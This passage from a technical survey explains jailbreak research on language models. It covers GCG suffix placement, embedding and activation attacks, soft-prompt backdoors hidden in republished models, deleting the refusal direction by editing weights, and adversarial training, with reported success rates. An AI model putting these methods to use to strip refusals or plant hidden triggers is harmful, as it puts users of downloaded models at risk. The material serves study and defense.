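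The requests and search settings also differed, so the choice of judge does not explain the whole range. But the last two rows describe the same replies. In that experiment, phrase matching gave a success rate of 39% even with no suffix, while both classifiers gave zero. The classifiers' results are much closer to the 4.2% that Wan and colleagues found by labelling GCG's outputs from Llama 2 by hand.

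### Where the tokens go

GCG normally puts its tokens after the request, mainly by convention. Eddoubi and colleagues also optimised tokens to go before the request, and tested both positions with 100 requests on each of five models with about seven billion parameters. Neither position was better overall. On Qwen2.5, the attack succeeded on 60% of requests with tokens before the request and 45% with tokens after it. On Mistral, it succeeded on 71% with tokens before the request and 94% with tokens after it.

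They then moved each string to the other end of the request without optimising it again, and counted the attack as successful if either placement worked. On Vicuna, this raised the success rate of strings optimised for the front from 83% to 99%. In most other tests of strings on the model they were optimised for, the gain was one percentage point or less. The second placement is also a second attempt, so some gain would be likely even if position made no difference.

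Counting both positions raised success rates more when a string optimised on one model was used against another. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna in their original position, and on 73% when Eddoubi and colleagues counted both positions. The same change added 36 to 44 percentage points on Vicuna for suffixes optimised on DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral models. Strings optimised for the front of the request worked on Vicuna about half the time, whichever of these four models they came from.

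This pattern suggests that Vicuna has a general weakness to odd text in front of a request, and that the details of the optimised string matter less there. Putting random tokens in the same place would test this. The gains from moving a suffix were smaller for other models, at most 15 points, so testing only one position will understate the risk much more for some models than for others.

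## Changes to embeddings and activations, from 2024

GCG computes gradients on embeddings, but its result has to be real tokens. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can instead feed optimised embeddings straight into the first layer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) described this attack briefly, and *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested it at length. Carlini and colleagues had already shown how easily an attacker could manipulate chat models by making tiny changes to pixels. Embedding attacks allow similarly fine adjustments to the input of text-only models.

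Let E be the table that gives each token its embedding. A token-level attack chooses tokens s₁ … sₙ from the vocabulary to minimise

−log p(target | E(request), E(s₁), …, E(sₙ))

An embedding attack chooses lists of numbers v₁ … vₙ to minimise

−log p(target | E(request), v₁, …, vₙ)

Every suffix of real tokens is also a permitted choice of v₁ … vₙ, so the best embeddings do at least as well as the best tokens. There are also far more embeddings to choose from. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a token carries at most 15 bits of information and a 20-token suffix about 300 bits, while a single embedding of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits.

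The search becomes simpler too. The weights stay fixed, and each step applies

v ← v − α · sign(gradient of the loss at v)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every number changes by the same small amount α, which was 0.001 in the 2024 experiments. The attack updates all positions at once, without shortlisting or checking candidates, and doesn't limit how far the embeddings can move. Schwinn and colleagues placed the attack embeddings after the request, as GCG does with its suffix, because changing the request's own embeddings risked spoiling the reply's text.

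In the 2023 experiments, the embedding attack made Llama 2 begin its reply with the attacker's target for every test request, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. GCG's usual budget is about 29,000 times that. This ratio overstates the embedding attack's advantage because it compares the average number of passes to first success with a fixed budget.

### Rounding back to tokens

An attacker can't send embeddings or activations to a hosted assistant, because the provider's software computes both from the user's text. The attacker could replace each optimised embedding with the nearest token and type the result, but the resulting text may have almost none of the embeddings' effect.

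Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the loss is

L(x, y) = 0.25x² + 2y²

The search starts at a token with the embedding (1, 1). Ten signed steps of 0.1 take it to the minimum at (0, 0).

| Embedding | Distance from (0, 0) | Loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the starting token | 1.41 | 2.25 | 11% |
| (0, 0), the optimised embedding | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| (0, 1), the nearest token | 1 | 2 | 14% |
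| (2, 0), a more distant token | 2 | 1 | 37% |

Rounding gives (0, 1), which is barely better than the starting point and worse than a token twice as far away. This happens because rounding picks a token by distance alone, while the loss rises eight times as steeply along y as along x. With 20 embeddings the errors can compound, because the search tuned each one to work with the unrounded values of the others. If the nearest token to each embedding is still the exclamation mark the search started from, rounding undoes all the search's changes.

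Even PEZ, which takes the nearest real tokens into account throughout its search, did far worse than GCG in the tests by Zou and colleagues. An attacker also can't simply reuse the embeddings on another open model, because different models have different embedding spaces.

### Success rates on open models

Schwinn and colleagues attacked four models with about seven billion parameters, using the 520 AdvBench requests. For each request, they ran 200 steps and generated a reply every ten steps, which gave 20 replies. The table shows the results with 20 optimised embeddings.

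| Model | Own embeddings per request: first reply after the target appeared | Own embeddings: any of 20 replies | One shared set: last reply | One shared set: any of 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.5% | 100% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Vicuna | 93.3% | 97.9% | 71.2% | 97.7% |
| Llama Guard | 95.8% | 100% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Mistral | 98.1% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Only the first two rows provide much evidence about refusal training, because Llama Guard is a safety classifier and the Mistral version was a base model without chat training.

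On Llama 2, the first-reply success rate of 68.5% is not far above the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG. The rate rises to 100% when the best of 20 replies is counted, so the gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in success rate.

The shared embeddings also worked on new requests. Schwinn and colleagues optimised a single embedding on 130 requests and tried it on the other 390. On Llama 2, it succeeded on 89.7% of them at the last step, while a set of 20 embeddings succeeded on 66.9%. Embeddings from near the end of the search generally did worse than earlier ones, which suggests that they had begun to overfit the target phrase.

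All these figures probably overstate how often the model gave real help. Schwinn and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and one of their published examples answers a question about one crime with advice on a different one. They also supplied the opening of the target response and let the model continue from there. Part of the effect may come from that opening, since Andriushchenko and colleagues had already used supplied openings as an attack on Claude. Schwinn and colleagues give no success rate for the opening without the adversarial embeddings.

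A separate classifier scored the replies for toxic language. Its scores rose significantly under attack for three of the models but not for Vicuna. On Llama 2, replies were more often toxic when the attack had reached a lower loss, which is better evidence that the embeddings themselves had an effect.

### Recovering unlearned information

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. Schwinn and colleagues used embedding attacks to test whether unlearning had removed the knowledge.

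Schwinn and colleagues attacked, among other models, a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the unlearned one answered 3.6%. They optimised a single embedding, shared across all the questions, to make the unlearned model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase that did not contain the answer. This raised the share of correct answers to 25.5%. The share reached 30.9% when they also converted the activations of intermediate layers into tokens, as though each were the last layer.

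The recovery looks nearly complete partly because the attacked model had many more chances to answer. A question counted as answered if the right name appeared in any reply generated over 100 steps, while the original model answered once. Drawing 100 samples from the unlearned model at a temperature of 2, with no attack on the embeddings, recovered 27.8%. The unlearned model evidently still held the knowledge, and an attacker could extract most of it through repeated attempts.

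They also trained Llama 2 on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, and then used two methods to make it unlearn some of the facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word overlap between its replies and the correct answers was 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack, and 0.49 to 0.54 with one.

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that embedding attacks are too powerful to audit unlearning. They optimised embeddings to make the model produce the answer and counted how many they needed. On TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors, Llama 2 needed an average of 2.95 embeddings after learning the facts and 3.06 to 3.40 after unlearning them with one of seven methods. The original Llama 2, which had never seen the facts, needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the number of embeddings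 needed did not show whether a model had ever learned the facts.

They then made the models produce random strings. One embedding was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A random string of 150 characters from a set of 94 contains about 983 bits, which fits easily into an embedding but would take at least 66 tokens in a text suffix. An attacker who includes the answer in the target output can therefore store it in the embedding and have the model reproduce it.

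This objection does not directly apply to the Harry Potter result, because the search never had access to the answers and so couldn't have stored them. The TOFU attack likewise used the same target, "Sure, the answer is", for every question. But a model pushed into answering confidently may also guess better, or its answers may overlap more with the correct wording by chance. Running the attack on a model that had never learned the facts would measure this effect, but Schwinn and colleagues report no such test.

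### Soft prompts hidden in shared models

An attacker can use an optimised embedding against a model that accepts only text by changing the model's embedding table. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024), the attacker downloads an open model, optimises an embedding, writes it into the table in place of a token's original row, and republishes the model. Whenever a user types that token, the model looks up the attacker's embedding.

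Many people download models from such third parties, often because someone has compressed them to run on cheaper hardware. One user's compressed version of Llama 2 had 248,317 downloads in March 2024.

In a harmless demonstration, Yang and colleagues optimised one embedding on ten question-and-answer pairs whose answers had been rewritten in the style of a film pirate. They assigned it to the token " é", which includes the leading space. When that token appeared in a new question, Llama 2 answered like a pirate in 98 of 100 cases and Mistral in 84, as judged by GPT-3.5. Other embeddings made Vicuna output a fixed false sentence word for word in 999 of 1,000 cases and made Mistral reveal its system prompt in 98 of 100.

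The rest of the model is unchanged, so the altered models scored exactly the same as the originals on a standard language benchmark. A person who tests the download without typing the trigger will see nothing wrong. The attacker can assign the embedding to a rare token that only he will type, or to a common one that ordinary users will type without knowing what it does. A filter that deletes out-of-place words caught 99% of the triggers when the token was "é", but as few as 3% when it was "Thanks." or "Thx."

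Yang and colleagues also made a jailbreak trigger that got past refusals on 96 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna, compared with 51 for a GCG suffix. GCG was at a disadvantage because it ran with 128 checks per step instead of the usual 512. Zou and colleagues had reported 98% for a universal GCG suffix on a Vicuna model of the same size.

### Changing activations

An embedding attack sets the numbers that enter the first layer at a few positions. An attack on activations changes the numbers that come out of a later layer, at any position, including positions in the reply as the model writes it. If the activation after layer 16 is (0.3, −1.2) and the attacker adds (0.5, 0.4), layer 17 receives (0.8, −0.8). There may be no text or embedding input that would have produced those numbers.

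*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) calls these "latent-space attacks" and distinguishes them from weight-space attacks, which fine-tune the model. One example, from *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025), pairs a harmful request with a harmless one of similar meaning and structure, and blends their activations at selected layers and tokens. For the model that refuses to discuss penguins, the attacker might pair "Describe a penguin" with "Describe a pigeon".

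The simplest activation attacks involve no search. Deleting the refusal direction, which easily beat GCG in the tests by Wan and colleagues, only requires subtracting one average activation from another beforehand. However, the attacker must run the model with modified software.

### Why not fine-tune the model?

Embedding attacks seem pointless, because anyone who can change embeddings or activations has the weights and could instead train the model on a few harmful examples until it stops refusing. The trained model would then work with ordinary text.

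Schwinn and colleagues reply that their attack takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps gave a success rate of 88.8% on the 390 test requests. A shared embedding attack matched that after 30 steps, reached 93.6% after 90, and needed a quarter of the memory. It also needed no examples of harmful answers.

However, a step takes a different amount of computation in each method. The shared attack averages its loss over 130 requests, so if every step covered all of them, 30 steps would take 3,900 passes. Fine-tuning with ten examples per step would take 500. Separate embeddings take nine passes per request, so they would also need more passes than fine-tuning after about 55 requests.

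*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding attacks and fine-tuning by how harmful the model's replies became. It tested 21 open models against nine attacks, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a knowledge benchmark. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness of its replies above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most severe attack was usually a form of fine-tuning that builds a jailbreak into the training examples. Fine-tuning therefore looks like the better choice for someone who wants a large volume of harmful text from an open model.

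Embedding attacks are a better test than fine-tuning of what a model has forgotten, because they leave its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning may teach the model the facts again. Every text suffix is also a possible set of embeddings, so a model that resisted all embeddings would resist all suffixes of the same length. However, no search can establish that a model resists all embeddings, and a successful embedding attack does not show that any text would have worked. A single embedding can make a model output 150 random characters, so embedding attacks will break models that are quite safe from typed input.

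### Training against embeddings and activations

Embedding attacks are fast, which makes them useful for adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly attacks a model and trains it to respond safely. With GCG, this requires a slow search for each training example. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search with a few gradient steps on the embeddings, a method known as continuous adversarial training.

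Each round starts with a harmful request x, a harmful reply and a refusal. The attack looks for the change δ to the request's embeddings that makes the harmful reply most probable, with the change to each embedding no longer than a limit ε. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower

−a · log [p(refusal | E(x) + δ) / p(harmful reply | E(x) + δ)] − log p(good answer | ordinary question)

The constant a sets the weight of the safety part. The last term prevents a model that refuses everything from scoring perfectly.

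Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models this way. Training took 13 to 17 minutes for each of the five larger ones. They then attacked the models with text, trying each attack prompt five times and averaging the results. The answer-quality columns show how often a judge model rated the tested model's answer to an ordinary instruction above an older OpenAI model's answer, corrected for length.

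| Model | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after | Answer quality before | Answer quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 64.4% | 7.8% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 13.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 41.8% | 5.0% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
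| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 4.4% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

The training clearly also protects against text attacks, including PAIR's readable prompts, which look nothing like small changes to embeddings, but it lowered the quality of the models' answers. GCG's success rate fell more on Mistral than on any other model except Vicuna, but Mistral's answers became so poor that the judge preferred the older model's 84% of the time. Some of Mistral's apparent safety may therefore come from a loss of ability. Qwen2.5's results are more encouraging, since it kept most of its quality while GCG's success rate fell by more than two thirds.

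Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, using 40 requests per model. They tested a published copy of each trained model and one they had retrained themselves. On Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, continuous training cut the success rate of bare harmful requests from 82.5% to 2.5%, but GCG still succeeded on 15% of requests with one copy and 22.5% with the other. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests before training and 30% or 32.5% after it, so the training gave almost no protection against GCG.

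The two copies of Llama 3 show that a low attack success rate can come with worse performance on harmless questions. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests to the published copy and 22.5% of those to the retrained one, compared with 10% before any adversarial training. The published copy did well on only 85% of 40 simple harmless questions, and the retrained copy on all of them.

MixAT, a 2025 method, adds text attacks to the training. It stopped GCG completely on Zephyr, and the model still did well on 97.5% of the harmless questions. On Llama 3, GCG still succeeded on 12.5% of requests after training, which was no improvement over the original model.

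Zhang and colleagues kept the same attacks but gave more weight to the examples that the model handled worst. The weights are proportional to exp(loss / c), so an example with a loss of 3 counts about seven times as much as one with a loss of 1 when c = 1, but only 1.2 times as much when c = 10. Adding this weighting to MixAT reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 to 5% without lowering the score on the harmless questions. Adding it to continuous training reduced the success rate of every attack on Llama 3 to zero, but the score on harmless questions fell to 65%. A version that recalculated c at every training step kept that score at 100%, but GCG still succeeded on 17.5% of requests.

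Why changes to embeddings should protect against text at all is not obvious. Fu and Wang offer a proof for a much simpler model, a linear transformer that learns to predict numbers from N examples in its prompt. If an attacker alters M of those examples by at most ρ each, the error is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding table, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given table, a larger ε in training lowers this upper bound on the error from altered inputs. But the error itself may not fall, and training with a different ε would also change the table.

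The formula suggests that a table with more equal singular values would be more robust, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for unequal ones. Vicuna's answer quality rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. But they had also cut the weight a on the safety term from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could explain the improvement in answer quality. On Llama 3.1, answer quality fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

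Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to activations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the attack uses 16 gradient steps to choose changes of limited size to the embeddings and to the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24. The attack tries to increase the loss on the harmless reply minus the loss on the harmful one, while the training tries to reduce this difference.

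Such training still depends on which harmful replies the developer supplies. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that existing methods simulate too narrow a range of harmful behaviour to protect against the variety of real jailbreaks, and proposes attacks that need no prescribed reply. The training also doesn't stop people who have the weights. The 21 models Hossain and colleagues tested included a Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, and at least one of their attacks overcame its refusals too.

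## How a successful attack changes the model's answer

Most attacks change a model's input, and their success is visible only in the output text. Since 2023, researchers have studied what happens in between in two ways. Some compare activations or probabilities in successful and failed attacks to find differences that accompany success. Others change one part of the computation and check whether the answer changes. This shows that the part can affect the answer, but an ordinary attack may work through a different part.

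### The first words of the reply

GCG's loss covers only the opening of a compliant reply, but the model often completes the reply because it chooses each token based on the ones before it. Suppose that before refusal training, the model that won't discuss penguins began its reply with "Sure" 90% of the time, and went on from "Sure" to describe a penguin 95% of the time. Training could cut the chance of "Sure" to 0.1% but leave the 95% unchanged. The chance of a description would then be about 0.1%, and the model would look safe. A suffix that raised the chance of "Sure" to 60% would raise the chance of a description to 57%.

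Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that real safety training works much like this. On 330 harmful requests, the smallest Llama 2 chat model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they started the replies of the base version, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For a base version of Gemma, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Starting the reply with a refusal is enough to make a model without safety training look almost as safe as one with it.

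In the opposite intervention, Qi and colleagues gave the Llama 2 chat model the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% of the time after 40.

They also measured where training had changed the model. At each position in a set of harmful answers, they compared the trained model's next-token probabilities p with the base model's probabilities q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

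D = Σᵥ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum is over all tokens in the vocabulary. If the trained model gives "I" a probability of 0.99 and "Sure" 0.01, while the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 2.2. If both models give the same probabilities, it is 0. In the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

Qi and colleagues blame the way developers train models. The example answers that people write for training don't start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. And once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that further training could penalise.

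To test this, researchers trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples of harmful requests that end in a refusal. The refusal came either right after the request or after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The training data also included ordinary questions to keep the model useful.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
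| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training almost eliminated successful attacks that supply the start of the answer, and it made the model's answers to ordinary questions only slightly worse. GCG still succeeded about half as often as before on the 330 requests and 29% as often on AdvBench, so its suffixes may do more than change the first few words.

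Fine-tuning attacks also depend on the first few tokens of the answer. Six training steps on harmful examples raised the Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its predictions for those tokens most. The rate reached 88.9% after full fine-tuning, but only 4.6% when Qi and colleagues added a penalty that mainly kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's.

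Developers can make the effect of safety training last further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, with one that introduces the training in stages. Averaged over three models, staged training suppressed unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of the reply.

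### The refusal direction

The opening depends on activations that the model computes before it writes anything. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern there that controls whether the model refuses. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average activation from the other:

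r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

They calculated r at every layer and at each template token after the user's message, then kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. To delete the direction from an activation x, they used

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the averages are (3, 5) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). For x = (2, 6), the dot product r̂ · x is 6, so x′ = (2, 6) − (3.6, 4.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). The new activation has no component along r̂, and its component at right angles to r̂ is unchanged.

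Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Deleting the direction at every layer and position made them refuse far less often and produce unsafe answers. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Because both experiments are interventions, they show that the direction causally affects refusal.

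An attacker can make the same effect permanent by editing the weights so that no layer can write along r̂. On HarmBench, this edit raised the success rate of plain harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen from 7.0% to 79.2%, about the same as GCG's 79.5%. On the smallest Llama 2, the success rate was 79.9% without the default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, but only 22.6% with it. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. With the system prompt, Llama 2 could therefore still refuse most requests even without the direction.

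The edit did little damage to general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

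It is less clear what the direction represents. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in content as well as in whether the model refuses them, so r might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts it answered, and applies the same addition and deletion tests to the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

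### Evidence for several directions

Deleting one direction disables refusal, but other directions may have the same effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for them. They optimized each direction so that deleting it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. The directions they found lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less on average than Arditi and colleagues' direction did.

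They then looked for whole regions of such directions. If b₁ and b₂ both control refusal, a mixture such as 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ may too. All the mixtures with non-negative weights form a cone. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In every one, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which deleting directions sampled from the cone reduced refusals. More of the samples worked poorly in the higher-dimensional cones.

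These directions could still be parts of a single mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found two directions at right angles to each other, so that deleting one has no immediate effect on the other. But deleting one weakened the other in later layers, because those layers combine their inputs nonlinearly. When they added a penalty for such effects, they still found several directions that controlled refusal, though each new one worked less well than the last. On a small Gemma 2 model, deleting four or more together worked better than deleting the original refusal direction, which suggests that they contribute separately. But all the searches used the same target answers and may have missed other mechanisms.

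*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. But adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so different reasons for refusing may act through a shared mechanism.

Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found one activation direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the activations still represented the request as harmful.

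### Suppressing the direction with text

Deleting a direction requires access to the running model, while a suffix works only through the input. Arditi and colleagues compared one adversarial suffix with random suffixes on 128 harmful requests to a small Qwen model. With random suffixes, the activation before the reply still pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, it looked much like the activation for a harmless request. This comparison shows only a correlation, for one suffix on one model.

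Wollschläger and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded suppressing one of their new directions. The resulting suffixes greatly weakened the direction and succeeded on 36% of requests, about the same rate as deleting it. This shows that text can suppress a direction that researchers found by adjusting activations. But the loss also rewarded an agreeable opening to the model's answer, so suppressing the direction may not explain all the successes.

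Cakar and colleagues, whose loss used only the original refusal direction, tried to suppress it at one place in the network, across one layer, at one position in every layer, or everywhere. On Llama 2, suppressing it everywhere scored highest by phrase matching, seven percentage points above suppressing it at a single place. They suggest that refusal may be spread across the network, though a broader loss may simply give the search a more useful gradient. With the HarmBench classifier, however, the broad loss scored 1% and the single-place loss 4%. Deleting the direction itself scored 62% with the same classifier, far more than the 200-step search over text achieved with either loss.

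Cakar and colleagues suggest that their attacks did worse on larger Gemma 3 models because larger models may spread refusal over more directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, which fits this idea. But Cakar and colleagues attacked the Gemma models with Soft-GCG, which targets the wording of the reply, and they tested the losses based on the refusal direction only on the smallest Llama 2 model. Deleting a single direction also still had a large effect on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 when it had no system prompt.

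### How suffixes draw attention from the request

Attention heads, which are parts of each layer, move information between positions and weight how much comes from each earlier token. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in the small Qwen model. These heads normally drew mostly on the harmful request. With the adversarial suffix present, they drew mostly on the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

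Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters and combined them with 741 harmful requests. To measure a passage's influence, they took the attention output Y at the last template token before the reply and the part y of it that came from that passage:

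influence = (y · Y) / (Y · Y)

The influences of all the passages add up to 1. For example, if the request contributes (1, −1) and the suffix contributes (3, 3), the total Y is (4, 2). The request's influence is 2/20 = 0.1 and the suffix's is 18/20 = 0.9.

In the upper half of the network, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the influence of other added text, including a hand-written instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase. The most widely effective suffixes also tended to have the most influence. These are correlations, but Ben-Tov and colleagues also intervened in two ways:

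- They blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens before the reply. This made nearly all of 1,000 successful jailbreaks fail. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text had this effect only occasionally.
- They copied the attention outputs at those template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones with the same request. This restored the jailbreak in most of 300 pairs.

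The copied activations came from real attacks, so this is stronger evidence about how GCG works than deleting a direction by hand.

The suffix also does more than produce an agreeable opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the opening themselves, adding a GCG suffix raised the success rate more than adding a row of exclamation marks. Blocking the suffix's path to the template tokens made most of these attacks fail, even with the opening supplied. This may be why GCG still sometimes worked after Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to recover from harmful openings.

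The template tokens also matter later in the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert assistant-turn markers partway through a reply, the activations at those markers separate harmful from harmless replies more clearly the longer the reply is. The signal is much weaker at the reply's own tokens. A model's activations can therefore contain information about the harm in its answer while the model continues writing it.

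Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found a similar separation among attention heads. They analysed successful attacks on a Llama 2 and a Llama 3 model, made with methods including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking. Some heads, mostly in early layers, helped the model refuse ordinary harmful requests but contributed much less under attack. Others, in the middle layers, kept responding to the harmful content. Suppressing eight of the early heads raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to over 95%.

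Yin and colleagues note that this route is sufficient, but that real attacks need not use it. Their sample is also highly selected. Of about 10,000 attack prompts, only 378 for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 turned a refusal into a successful attack. The persistent response in the middle layers seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' observation that the refusal signal almost disappeared, but the two studies used different models, attacks and measurements.

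### Traces of different attacks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared hand-written jailbreaks with GCG on two Vicuna models, a Qwen model and MPT. For each of 352 harmful requests, they subtracted the activation without the jailbreak from the activation with it. The differences formed a separate cluster for each type of attack. GCG's differences also clustered, although its suffixes varied from request to request and shared no readable meaning. In the Vicuna models, attacks that restricted the style of the answer lay close together, and so did attacks that assigned the model an evil character.

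Ball and colleagues averaged the differences for each attack type into a "jailbreak vector". Despite the attacks' separate traces, the vectors for different types pointed in partly similar directions. Their cosine similarities were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

They then subtracted each vector from the activations during attacks that had worked before. On Qwen, subtracting the GCG vector stopped every attack tested, including hand-written ones, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left 61% working. Adding the GCG vector to plain harmful requests made Qwen answer 93% of them, and adding a random vector had no such effect.

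These interventions show that the vectors can switch compliance on and off, but the attacks may still produce compliance in different ways. Each vector contrasts a request that the model refuses with a version that it usually answers, so the vectors are likely to be somewhat similar even if the attacks have only their outcome in common.

Ball and colleagues also measured how far the activations pointed along a harmfulness direction. Successful attacks lowered this measure in most of the models, but the size of the fall did not match the success rate. Attacks that hid the request among other writing tasks lowered it most but were not the most successful, while an attack that made Qwen play an evil confidant worked 97% of the time and lowered it relatively little. The falls were much smaller on MPT. These results are correlational. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes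 in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), a later study of GCG alone, found that a larger push away from the refusal direction was associated with more transfer.

Researchers know least about how prompts written by an attacking model change the target model's answer. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery did not test PAIR or similar search methods, and Yin and colleagues pooled PAIR's prompts with those from the other attacks. PAIR's prompts read like hand-written ones and might affect the model in similar ways, but neither study tested this.

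### Different changes to the output

Refusal explains only some of the changes that attackers want. The table compares what different attacks have to achieve.

| Change in the output | What the attack has to achieve | Typical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Any reply that really answers the request | Role play, PAIR, GCG suffixes, deleting the refusal direction |
| Exact string | Every token of one text, in order | GCG with a fixed sentence as its target, soft prompts |
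| Hijacked task | The attacker's instruction carried out in place of the user's | Prompt injection |
| Wrong label | A different label with the highest score | Letter changes, synonym swaps, universal triggers |
| Degraded text | Worse answers, often without the attacker intending it | Injections that disrupt the user's task, heavy changes to activations |

An attack meant to make the model comply only has to stop it from refusing, and the model can then write the answer itself. Forcing an exact string is harder because the attack has to control every token. If each of 16 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model writes the full string only 19% of the time. Soft prompts can force even strings of random characters, which the model would be unlikely to write otherwise.

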